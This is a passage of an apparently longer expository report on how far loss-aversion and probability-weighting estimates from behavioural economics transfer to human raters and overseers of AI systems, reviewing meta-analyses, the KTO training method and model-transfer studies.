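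That agreement is not evidence for 2.25, because λ can be estimated only from gambles that mix gains with losses. Relative to the gambler's position before the first bet, the winner ends up with a gain of $10, $5 or nothing, and the loser with a loss of $10, $5 or nothing. λ plays no part in the winner's choice. For the loser, it multiplies the value of accepting and the value of refusing by the same amount, so it can't affect which is better.

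An estimate of λ also means little without the equation used to fit it. Some researchers give gains and losses different exponents, which makes λ depend on the unit of money. If the exponents are 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a person whose λ is 2 with amounts in dollars has a λ of 1.26 with amounts in cents. Her choices are the same in both cases. When the two exponents are equal, λ doesn't depend on the unit.

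### Two averages and the spread around them

A developer who wants a better number than 2.25 can turn to meta-analyses, but they disagree. The published version of *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown et al., 2024) pools 607 estimates from 150 articles and puts the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) puts λ at about 1.31. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) notes that the confidence interval around 1.31 reaches down to 1.1, and that only six of the 19 studies behind the estimate found significant loss aversion.

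Brown and colleagues accepted any empirical paper that estimated a loss-aversion coefficient, and used the coefficient as reported. Their collection covers laboratory and field experiments, surveys, share prices, television game shows and one study of monkeys. Walasek and colleagues included only published experiments with gambles that mixed gains and losses, and only if they could obtain the raw data, which left 17 articles. They then fitted one version of prospect theory to all the data, so their estimates at least measure the same quantity.

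Part of the gap may also come from how λ is averaged. λ is a ratio that can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few extremely loss-averse people can pull up a study's mean. In 85 cases, Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median of participants' individual λs. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and another who weighs gains twice as heavily as losses. The two people's λs are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 rather than 1, although their attitudes should cancel out.

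Selective publication could also play a small part. Values in the unpublished papers in Brown and colleagues' collection were about 0.27 lower than in the published ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

For a developer, the prediction interval matters more than the gap between these averages. The working paper estimates that the true value varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 0.743. Brown and colleagues assume these values follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail and excludes negative numbers. On that assumption, the true λ in a new paper should fall between about 0.9 and 3.8 in 95% of cases, a range ten times as wide as the interval for the mean. In about one new paper in five, λ would be below 1.33, the point at which the rater in the savings example switches from the deposit account to the fund.

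Picking out the studies that most resemble the rating of chatbot answers hardly helps. Brown and colleagues recorded many features of each study, such as the participants, task, reward and equation, but together these explained only 14.4% of the variance between estimates.

### Stakes, and the other gambles on the list

Some psychologists doubt that λ measures a general tendency. David Gal and Derek Rucker made this case in 2018, and *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) sets out the main objections. Much of the classic evidence comes from the endowment effect, in which people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to acquire it, and from their habit of sticking with what they have. Inertia could explain both. Risky bets provide better evidence, but in them loss aversion appears only under certain conditions. The stakes must be substantial, for example, and the result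 also depends on which option is the status quo.

Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, defended the concept with five samples totaling 17,720 people. People with more knowledge or experience of a subject were less loss-averse, but those at every level of both still showed loss aversion. Older consumers were more loss-averse than younger ones. Mrkva and colleagues therefore doubted that status quo bias, or the use of educated laboratory samples, fully explains loss aversion.

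They also found that car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy were less loss-averse about it, but not about comfort. If raters are like these car buyers, even a developer who accepts the defence may need one λ for a rater on questions about tax and another for the same rater on questions about cooking.

Zeif and Yechiam suspected that the questions had produced much of the effect. In one of Mrkva and colleagues' tasks, participants considered four investments, each with an even chance of winning $100 or losing a fixed amount ($10, $25, $50 or $100). Someone who rejects all four must weigh losses at least ten times as heavily as gains. Someone who accepts all four may weigh them equally or may weigh gains more heavily, but their answers don't show which. The task can therefore register a wide range of loss aversion but very little of the opposite. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that people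 who answered at random would have an average λ of 3.47.

Zeif and Yechiam first gave Mrkva and colleagues' tasks to 400 people online and found loss aversion again. In a small lottery that set a gain of 6 against losses of 2 to 7, the mean λ was 1.59 when the losses grew from one question to the next and 1.32 when the same questions came in random order. Only 22.8% of participants accepted the gamble in which the gain and the loss were equal. Zeif and Yechiam then gave 401 other people a symmetrical list, with a gain of $6 against losses of $4 to $8. The mean λ was 0.92, and 50.7% accepted the equal gamble. With symmetrical lists and larger amounts, λ rose to 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and to 1.54 for amounts such as $100.

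The money in these tasks was imaginary, so the exact figures may not hold for real losses. But Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart had already reported a similar result in 2015. They made loss aversion disappear or even reverse by changing the range of gains and losses participants saw. Their reply to critics, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, maintains that estimates of λ do not reliably measure loss aversion.

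These results count against the form of the value function as well as the estimate of λ. λ is a constant in that function, so it should be the same at $6 and at $100, and it should not depend on the other gambles on the list. If λ varies with stakes, a developer also has to decide which stakes apply to a rater. In the savings example, the user could lose $3,000, but the rater judging the advice loses nothing.

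### One set of choices, several values of λ

Researchers can calculate λ from the same choices in different ways. Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee, in *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, compared four common methods on ten existing datasets, with 686 participants and more than 140,000 choices. In every dataset, people chose between nothing and a gamble with equal chances of a gain and a loss. Two of the methods fitted prospect theory to each person's choices, one by maximum likelihood and one by Bayesian estimation. The third was a logistic regression, where λ is the weight on the loss divided by the weight on the gain. The fourth was a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence for one option.

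The median λ of a dataset did not vary significantly between methods, but estimates for individuals depended heavily on the method. The two prospect-theory methods ranked people in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.995, but their correlation was only about 0.69 with the logistic regression and about 0.40 with the drift-diffusion model. The share of people who counted as loss-averse also depended on the method. Across all the data, the average λ was 1.54, with a standard deviation of 0.40 between datasets and 0.30 between methods, although ten datasets and four methods are too few to estimate either standard deviation precisely.

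Comparisons between groups of people can be just as sensitive to modelling choices. In earlier studies, whether men or women were more loss-averse depended on the definition of loss aversion. Georgalos (2024) followed up these results with a different utility function and found that women were more loss-averse under every definition.

### People who weigh gains more than losses

A study's average λ can be well above 1 even if many participants have a λ below 1. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, call such people loss-tolerant. They offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a choice between nothing and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The gamble loses a dollar on average, and if value is proportional to money, only someone with a λ below 0.83 should take it. In the sample, 60% took it, compared with 28% of students at the University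 of Pittsburgh.

Chapman and colleagues also asked 87 economists to predict these results. Their average guess was nearly right for the students, at 31%, but wrong for the general population, at 30%. Only 10% of the economists would have taken the gamble themselves. A developer who relies on intuition or on colleagues' reactions could easily make the same mistake about a pool of raters.

One gamble cannot separate loss tolerance from a general taste for risk, so the researchers also estimated λ for each person. They chose each new question based on the person's previous answers. The procedure initially assumes that people are considerably loss-averse, so it does not favour a finding of loss tolerance. In three representative surveys, with 3,000 people in total, 57%, 47% and 55% were loss-tolerant. In student samples, the figures were 32%, 22% and 16%. People with high cognitive ability were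 more often loss-averse.

Participants were cautious when they could not lose anything, which counts against the objection that they gamble freely with money they do not regard as their own. Only 39% of the representative sample preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, a smaller share than among the students. Loss-tolerant participants were also more likely to report recent gambling and held more of their assets in shares, which suggests that the measure captures something beyond the survey.

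This conflicts with Brown and colleagues, who found slightly higher values of λ in general populations than among students. However, they compared studies that also differed in method, whereas Chapman and colleagues used almost the same procedure for both groups. Earlier surveys may also have missed loss tolerance because of the gambles they offered. One survey of a general population, with a median λ of 2.38, used 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average, so people who would have accepted a gamble that loses on average had no chance to show it. The comparison by Chapman and colleagues therefore deserves more weight on this point, at least for the United States.

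Students differ among themselves as well. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, ran two laboratory experiments with 1,524 participants. In one, 500 people decided how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were certain, such as 20 cents a line. Others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. In the researchers' model, people compare what they earn with what they expected to earn, and an uncertain rate motivates a person as much as a certain rate of

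average rate − 0.25 × (λ − 1) × (high rate − low rate).

At a λ of 1.65, an even chance of 10 or 30 cents is as attractive as a certain 16.75 cents. At a λ of 0.5, the same chance is as attractive as a certain 22.5 cents, so the uncertainty makes the person work more.

The mean λ was 1.65, but 29.4% of the 453 people whose choices fitted the model had a λ below 1. Even after 30 choices each, the researchers could not classify half of the 453 with statistical confidence, because their λ was too close to 1 or their choices were too inconsistent. When the researchers later raised people's expected earnings, those with a higher λ increased their effort more. The average response in a group can therefore differ from the response of a person with the average λ, and Campos-Mercade and colleagues show that the two can even have opposite signs.

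A developer also cannot put the 1.65 straight into the value function at the start of this section, because in the model of Campos-Mercade and colleagues, people care both about the money itself and about gaining or losing relative to expectations. A dollar above a fixed reference point therefore counts for 1 + 1 = 2, and a dollar below it counts for 1 + 1.65 = 2.65. Prospect theory's λ is the ratio of the second to the first, about 1.33.

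### What a wrong λ does to an overseer's values

Suppose an overseer approves or rejects the plans of an AI agent that runs an online shop. She is undecided whenever a plan has equal chances of a gain and a loss and the gain is three times the loss, such as a gain of $3,000 or a loss of $1,000. A dollar lost therefore weighs as much in her choices as three dollars gained. Part of this extra weight on losses may come from loss aversion, and the rest from a considered judgment, perhaps because the shop has little cash in reserve.

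A developer who wants to remove the bias has to split the 3 into λ and an unbiased weight w. If value is proportional to money, w = 3/λ. The agent then has to decide whether to go ahead with a new plan that has an even chance of gaining $2,000 or losing $1,000. It should go ahead if w is below 2.

| Assumed λ | Source of the number | Inferred weight of a loss (3/λ) | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Low end of the range for a new paper | 3.33 | Reject |
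| 1.31 | Walasek and colleagues | 2.29 | Reject |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues | 1.53 | Accept |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | 1.33 | Accept |
| 3.8 | High end of the range for a new paper | 0.79 | Accept |

The overseer's behaviour is the same in every row. With λ = 1.31, the agent infers that she wants losses to count more than twice as much as gains. With 2.25, it infers that she wants them to count only a little more than gains. With 3.8, it infers that she wants them to count less than gains, so the agent would accept some plans that lose money on average. The other parts of prospect theory change the inferred weight further. If the developer also borrows the exponent of 0.88, the 3 becomes 2.63, and the inferred weight at λ = 2.25 falls from 1.33 to 1.17.

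The error is largest if she is loss-tolerant. If her true λ is 0.5, her considered weight on losses is 6, but her bias makes it look like 3. Dividing by 2.25 lowers the developer's estimate from 3 to 1.33, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected estimate.

### KTO, a training method built on the value function

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds prospect theory into the training of language models. It learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, needs pairs of answers with one marked as better.

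The developer in the shop example uses the value function to try to subtract loss aversion from an overseer's choices and find out what the overseer wants. In KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues instead treat the value function as a description of how people experience a model's answers, and they train the model to maximize that experienced value, biases included.

The "outcome" in KTO is a quantity r, the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since training began. If the model now gives an answer with twice its original probability, r is 0.69. The reference point z is an estimate of the average r over the model's own answers, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall. The value of an example is

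λ_D × logistic(k(r − z)) if the answer is desirable, and λ_U × logistic(k(z − r)) if it is undesirable,

where k sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training raises this value, which makes desirable answers more probable relative to the reference point and undesirable ones less so.

The method, named after Kahneman and Tversky, keeps prospect theory's reference point and its diminishing sensitivity to large gains and losses. It replaces the exponent of 0.88 with the logistic curve, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. It leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model might give. It also replaces λ = 2.25 with two weights, λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, so its standard form has no loss aversion.

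When developers do adjust the weights, the usual advice is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. With equal numbers of each, this means a λ between 0.67 and 1. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, λ_D should be 10 to 15 times λ_U, simply to make up for the imbalance. They found this rule by trying different settings, and they suggest the reverse for tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic output.

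They also varied λ_D while training one model on equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. The scores below are percentages on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Weight of undesirable relative to desirable answers | GSM8K | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
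| 1 (default) | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

The setting closest to the human estimates, a weight of 2, had by far the lowest score on mixed reasoning and the second lowest on mathematics. These scores are not evidence against loss aversion in people, because the tests measure whether a model solves problems. The best weight for that purpose depends on how the training works, not on how people feel about bad answers. The weights also apply to examples according to their label, whereas λ in prospect theory applies to outcomes below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the two match only if training ends with every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

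KTO's success is no better as evidence for loss aversion, because KTO weighted gains and losses equally. It matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and it raised one model's GSM8K score from 40.0 to 53.5. Its lead was larger when people did the judging. Replacing its symmetrical curve with one that is steeper for losses, as DPO's is, lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points, and removing the reference point lowered it by 4. So some features of prospect theory did help, though possibly for reasons unrelated to psychology. Because the logistic curve is flat at both ends, examples that the model finds extremely hard to fit have almost no influence on training, and many of those may be mislabeled.

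Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a function derived from gambles for money almost certainly differs from the way people judge text. They leave open which function is right for text, and they do not claim to have measured human values.

### Which parts of the estimate an overseer might share

The direction of the bias transfers only under certain conditions. As a group, students will probably weigh a possible $100 loss more heavily than an equal gain. Raters whose backgrounds are closer to those of the general population may weigh either losses or gains more heavily, and small stakes weaken loss aversion further. A developer should test for the direction of the bias before correcting for it.

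The mathematical form is a useful approximation, but λ is unlikely to stay constant outside the range of stakes and options in which the developer measured it. She also has to choose a reference point, which is less obvious for a chatbot's answer than for a gamble.

The population average does not transfer to overseers, so neither 2.25 nor 1.955 is a safe default. In the shop example, using 1.31 instead of 1.955 reverses the agent's decision. Without measurements of overseers, the literature supports nothing narrower than a range of roughly 0.9 to 3.8, and even that range assumes that overseers' work resembles the published studies.

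A λ measured for each individual is more promising. Chapman and colleagues questioned 2,000 people twice, six months apart, and found that λ was as stable as their measures of patience and risk aversion. But they used the same procedure both times, and Abburu and colleagues found that a person's position can change considerably when only the method of calculation changes. No study here measured the same person's λ both in gambles and in judgments of an AI's work, so a developer who needs λ for those judgments would have to estimate it from them, with enough choices to tell a real difference from noise.

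## Risk attitudes: from one method, task or dataset to another

The loss-aversion coefficient λ matters only when an option could leave a person worse off. Prospect theory uses two curves to predict choices without possible losses, such as between a certain $40 and an even chance of $100. One curve describes how the value of money grows with the amount, and the other describes how much weight the person gives to each probability. Researchers have published hundreds of estimates of these curves. They have also tested transfer more directly by fitting a model to one group of people or one set of gambles and checking its predictions on another.

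### Two curves and their averages

The first curve is prospect theory's value function for gains, with the exponent α now written as 1 − ρ:

v(x) = x^(1 − ρ).

The parameter ρ is the utility curvature. At ρ = 0, a gain of $200 is worth exactly twice as much as a gain of $100, and at ρ = 0.33 it is worth 1.6 times as much. Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 corresponds to a ρ of 0.12. The second curve turns a stated probability p into a decision weight:

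w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

When γ and δ both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. A likelihood sensitivity γ below 1 pulls weights towards the middle, so a person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The elevation δ raises or lowers the whole curve, which makes a person more optimistic or pessimistic about gains.

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 participants in 69 countries.

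| Parameter | Average | 95% credible interval | Variance between studies that study features explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature ρ, for gains | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.36 | 49.5% |
| Sensitivity γ | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 21.5% |
| Elevation δ | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.02 | 20.9% |

A person with the average γ and δ treats a 1% chance as about 4%, a 90% chance as about 81%, and a 50% chance as almost exactly 50%. If she weighted probabilities correctly but had the average utility curvature, she would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $36.

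As with λ, the averages are far more precise than any prediction for a new group. Imai and colleagues estimate a 99.2% probability that a new study would find a sensitivity (γ) below 1, and a 95.4% probability that it would find a curvature (ρ) above 0. Their model assumes that true values follow a bell curve, so these figures imply 95% prediction intervals of roughly 0.42 to 0.94 for γ and −0.05 to 0.71 for ρ. An even chance of $100 is worth $52 at the low end of the interval for ρ and $9 at the high end.

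Suppose an overseer would spend $400 to remove a 1% chance that an AI agent deletes a customer's records. A developer wants to know how bad the overseer thinks the deletion would be. If value is proportional to money, the answer in dollars is $400 divided by the weight the overseer gives to a 1% chance.

| Assumed γ | Weight of a 1% chance | Inferred cost of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (low end for a new study) | 12% | $3,200 |
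| 0.68 (average) | 4.1% | $9,700 |
| 0.94 (high end for a new study) | 1.3% | $31,000 |
| 1 (no distortion) | 1% | $40,000 |

Almost any plausible γ lowers the estimate below $40,000, so the direction of probability weighting transfers better than that of loss aversion, which disappears or reverses in many groups. But the corrected estimate varies about tenfold, and an agent that puts the damage at $3,200 will take risks it would refuse at $31,000.

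Even the direction holds only for stated probabilities. Imai and colleagues left out studies in which people learned the probabilities by sampling, and note that many of those studies found the opposite pattern, with γ above 1. At γ = 1.3, a 1% chance is weighted as if it were about 0.25%. An overseer who has read that an agent fails in 1% of cases might therefore overweight the failures, while one who has only watched the agent work might underweight them.

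### The measuring method

Study features do little to narrow these ranges. Imai and colleagues recorded features such as the participants, type of reward, continent, formulas used and measuring method. The width of a prediction interval depends on the square root of the unexplained variance, so explaining 21.5% of the variance in sensitivity narrows its interval by only about 11%. The interval for curvature narrows the most, by about 29%.

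The most informative feature was the measurement method. In a binary choice, a participant picks one of two options. In a certainty-equivalent list, she compares one gamble with a series of increasing sure amounts, and the row where she switches from the gamble to the sure amount shows what the gamble is worth to her. If she switches at $35, she should also pick the gamble when a separate question offers it against $30. Prospect theory implicitly assumes that she will, because nothing in the theory depends on the format of the question. This assumption is called procedure invariance.

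Studies that used certainty-equivalent lists found a curvature 0.25 lower and a sensitivity (γ) 0.17 lower than studies that used binary choices. With that gap, a group with a γ of 0.75 in binary choices would have a γ of 0.58 in a list, and the weight it gives a 1% chance would rise from about 3% to 6.5%. The method accounts for more than a third of the explained variance in both parameters, but only about 18% of the total variance between studies for curvature and 8% for sensitivity. Imai and colleagues found no clear difference between methods for elevation.

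Imai and colleagues warn against concluding that the method causes the difference. Nobody assigned methods to studies at random, and researchers who prefer lists may also differ in the stakes they offer or the way they display probabilities. One of the largest gaps is between binary choices and lottery menus, in which participants choose from a range of gambles. Studies with menus found a curvature 0.30 higher, but 12 of their 22 estimates came from a single paper with an unusual design. There is better evidence for the difference between lists and binary choices, because Ranoua Bouchouicha and co-authors presented identical choices in both formats. Imai and colleagues regard that experiment as support for a causal effect.

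A developer whose raters pick the better of two answers should therefore prefer estimates from binary choices. If the raters score each answer, neither format is a close match. Whether the rewards are real or imaginary may matter too. Sensitivity was 0.11 lower in studies with imaginary money than in those with real money, and a rater who judges advice about someone else's savings has no money of her own at risk.

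Mixing parameters from different studies can also produce wrong predictions. Suppose people value an even chance of $100 at $36. One researcher fits a model without probability weighting and explains the $36 by a curvature of 0.33. Another assumes that value is proportional to money and explains it by a weight of 0.36 on the even chance. Both models fit the data perfectly. A developer who combines the first study's curvature with the second's weight counts the same caution twice and predicts a value of about $22.

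Researchers also disagree about what causes probability weighting, and the cause affects what a developer should do about it. Imai and colleagues favour explanations in which people perceive or process numbers imprecisely. They cite an experiment by Ryan Oprea that removed all risk from the options but kept them just as complicated, and produced the same insensitivity. In another experiment, by Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider, the insensitivity disappeared when participants saw samples of outcomes as well as the full description. If weighting comes from confusion and not from a preference for particular odds, it is easier to justify treating it as an error. γ would also depend on how hard a question is to understand, so a value estimated from simple gambles might be too high for long, technical answers. Presenting the odds more clearly could then help more than correcting for the weighting afterwards.

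### Fitting a model to one group and testing it on another

A parameter could vary between groups without doing much damage to predictions. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measured the damage directly. Their data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. Each participant had stated which certain amount was worth as much to her as a gamble with two possible prizes. The researchers fitted a model to one group, used it to predict the amounts in another, and computed

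normalized transfer error = (error on the new group of the model fitted to the old group) / (smallest error on the new group of any model fitted to the new group itself).

A ratio of 1 means that the borrowed model does as well as the best local model, which has access to the new group's own answers. If the borrowed model typically misses by $6 and the best local model by $3, the ratio is 2. Dividing by the best local error adjusts for the fact that some groups are harder to predict with any model.

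Andrews and colleagues compared prospect theory with machine-learning methods that use no psychological theory. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts gambles by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $50, and predicts the average answer for each resulting set. Within a single group, prospect theory's errors were on average 6% larger than the random forest's. Between groups, prospect theory did better. From the 5th to the 95th percentile, the ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both can therefore transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest does much worse when a transfer goes badly.

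The gambles, more than the people, explain this result. In one of the 14 papers, samples from 29 countries answered questions about the same 27 gambles, and a sample from a 30th country answered 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on these samples alone, the methods' ranges of raw error became indistinguishable, though a slight gap remained in normalized error. If all samples share the same gambles, a model only has to reproduce the answers people gave to each one. Where a new group's answers differ, every model borrowed from other groups is wrong in the same way.

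A model has to extrapolate when it predicts the value of new gambles. Andrews and colleagues give the example of people who value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A simple economic model with a curvature parameter can fit this answer, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for everything. For a new gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and otherwise $10, the economic model predicts just under $11, close to the $11 that people report in the example. The tree still predicts $3, although the gamble can't pay less than $10. In the real data, the random forest did worst when it was trained on one of three groups whose gambles all had the same prizes. Its expected error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when it was trained on other groups.

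This is good evidence for transferring the mathematical form. A developer who has measured raters on one kind of question will probably predict their judgments on another kind better with a formula that relates the two than with a flexible model of past ratings alone. The evidence for transferring the numbers is weaker. A ratio of 2.62 is a large error, and the comparison on identical gambles shows that theory does little to prevent errors when the people differ. This test also used a version of prospect theory without λ, so it can't show whether loss aversion transfers. The 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges should cover at least 81% of new groups only if those groups come from the same population of laboratory samples, which does not include people who rate chatbots.

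### Thousands of gambles and a noisier crowd

Random forests may have done badly because each was trained on so little data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much larger dataset, choices13k. Workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between gambles in about 13,000 pairs, with an average of 16 workers for each pair. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) used almost 10,000 of these pairs to search for a better theory of risky choice.

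They trained a series of neural networks, each less constrained than the last. The first had to multiply each outcome's value by its true probability, but could learn any value curve. The second could also learn any probability weighting curve, which makes it a flexible form of prospect theory. The last could use all the information about both gambles in any way. The table shows how often each network picked the option that most participants preferred.

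| What the network could learn | Correct majority preference |
|---|---|
| Any value curve | 81.4% |
| Any value curve and any weighting curve | 82.3% |
| Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |

The learned curves closely resembled the ones psychologists had devised. Value rose more slowly as amounts grew, losses and gains differed, and small probabilities received extra weight, though much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues think this is partly because their gambles were more varied than those in the classic studies. Researchers often designed the classic gambles to bring out an anomaly, which is another reason to doubt that the average γ applies to ordinary decisions.

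The jump to the last row of the table shows that the value of a gamble depends on the alternative, which no fixed pair of curves can capture. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that predicted 84.2% of majority preferences. It has two value curves, one with loss aversion and one without, and two weighting curves, one that overweights small probabilities and one that is a straight line. The model mixes the curves differently for each pair of gambles. The largest and smallest outcomes and their variability best predicted which value curve it used. So a person's λ and γ may change with the question. A developer could use the correct average for each and still be wrong about most individual comparisons.

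Other researchers later tested how well networks of this kind predict choices outside the dataset they were trained on. They compared choices13k with CPC15, an earlier dataset of laboratory choices by students at two Israeli universities, collected for a choice prediction competition. A network trained on CPC15 predicted the share of people choosing each option with an error of about 7 percentage points on new gambles from CPC15, but about 17 points on choices13k. These figures are root mean squared errors, which give large errors extra weight. Networks trained on choices13k did no better on the laboratory data than a random forest, despite their far larger training set. Every model did much better on data from its own source.

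The networks differed most in their predictions for pairs where one gamble was clearly better. In some of these pairs, one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. For 95% of such pairs in the laboratory data, between 84% and 100% of choices went to the better gamble. In the online data, the range was 62% to 97%.

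The researchers suspected that the online workers had the same preferences as the students but made more random errors. They tested this by leaving the laboratory network unchanged and adding two sources of noise to its predictions. If P is the share of laboratory participants who would pick an option, the predicted share online is

0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × logistic(0.62 × log-odds of P).

The first term represents the 28% of workers who guess. The second represents the others, who choose as the students do but less consistently, as if β were 38% lower. Under this model, 76% of workers would pick an option that 95% of students would pick. Fitting only the 28% and the 38% to the online data reduced the typical error from 16 to 12 percentage points, which closed more than half of the gap to a network trained on choices13k.

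This is moderately good news for a developer, because noise is easier to estimate than a new set of curves. If raters differ from laboratory participants only in noise, the developer can keep the published form and fit the level of error. But the adjustment left a good part of the gap unexplained. The two datasets also shared few gambles, and their participants received feedback in slightly different ways. Both datasets contained only group percentages, which can be the same whether everyone chooses a little erratically or some people guess and others never err. A developer could improve the data by removing a few raters only in the second case.

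Noise in people's choices can also look like a risk attitude. Suppose a participant with no aversion to risk chooses between a gamble and a sure payment ten times, and would take the gamble eight times if she answered carefully. If she guesses on half of the questions, she will take it about six and a half times and look more cautious. In a task where careful answers would lead her to gamble only twice, the same guessing makes her look bolder. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis which concluded that cognitive ability is related to how often people make errors and not to how much risk they want. A developer who ignores differences in noise between raters could therefore mistake them for differences in values.

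### Theory as a starting point for new data

A developer can use a published theory as a network's starting point, so that the network doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. Bourgin and colleagues call this a cognitive model prior. They used BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a theory that had performed well in competitions to predict risky choices. In BEAST, a person compares the gambles' expected values and also imagines a few outcomes of each. Some of these are biased, for example because she assumes the worst or treats all outcomes as equally likely.

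Bourgin and colleagues first generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each option. They then trained a neural network on these predictions until it closely reproduced them. Finally, they continued training on real human choices, keeping the adjustments small enough to preserve what the network had already learned.

On the CPC15 competition data, the network that started from BEAST missed by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST alone and about 27 for a network trained only on the few human choices available. On choices13k, starting from BEAST helped most when human data were scarce. With 1% of the training data, or roughly 100 pairs of gambles, the error was 13 points for the network that started from BEAST and 20 for the one that did not. With all the training data, both networks missed by just under 10 points.

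Plonsky et al., in *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioral Theories and Machine Learning*, combined theory and data differently, by giving a machine-learning algorithm the psychological quantities in BEAST as additional inputs. Their model won a second competition, outperformed deep learning on large datasets, and generalized well across experimental contexts. Theory can therefore remain useful even when data are plentiful.

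The same approach could work for raters. A developer would start from published parameters, collect a few hundred judgments, and adjust the model wherever the data contradict the theory. If the published γ is wrong for these raters, the developer would need some extra data, but the error wouldn't permanently distort the model. However, Bourgin and colleagues trained their network only to predict choices, and even a perfect prediction of a rater's choices would not show which choices were mistakes.

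### The same person on another occasion or another task

A group's average can be stable even if its members' values change. *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* reports a laboratory experiment that measured people's attitudes to risk on two occasions. The averages were remarkably stable, but the values for individuals were not.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, examined the question on a much larger scale, with 358 measures of people's attitudes to risk and 579,114 respondents. They distinguish three kinds of measure. In propensity measures, people report how willing they are to take risks. In frequency measures, they report how often they do risky things, such as drinking or gambling. Behavioural measures, the source of most bias parameters, record choices in tasks such as lotteries.

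Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. It was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and only 0.25 for behavioural ones. Self-reports about smoking had a reliability of 0.91, but there is no behavioural figure for smoking because the behavioural tasks covered only gambling, investment, insurance and work.

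With a reliability of 0.25, a developer can learn little about one rater from one task. If her score is one standard deviation above the average, the best estimate of her true position is only a quarter of a standard deviation above it, and the rest of the gap is, on average, noise. A correction based on her score alone would mostly correct for that noise, so a sensible developer would stay close to the group's average until the rater had answered many more questions.

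Low reliability also limits how closely two measures can agree, because the correlation between two scores cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a self-report with a reliability of 0.61 and a lottery task with a reliability of 0.25, the limit is 0.39, even if both measure the same trait. For two such lottery tasks, it is 0.25. Bagaïni and colleagues found low agreement across measures and question whether the measures capture the same thing, but part of the disagreement must come from noise within each task.

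Frey, Pedroni and colleagues are more optimistic about the trait itself in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults and again found only weak correlations between self-reports and behavioural tasks. But among the self-reports they found a general factor of risk preference that extended to reports of real risky activities and was highly stable over time. This suggests that people differ in a lasting way, but that gambles measure this difference poorly. Unfortunately for value learning, a general willingness to take risks is not a parameter in any choice formula, so a developer who learns that a rater calls herself cautious doesn't know what γ or ρ to assign to her.

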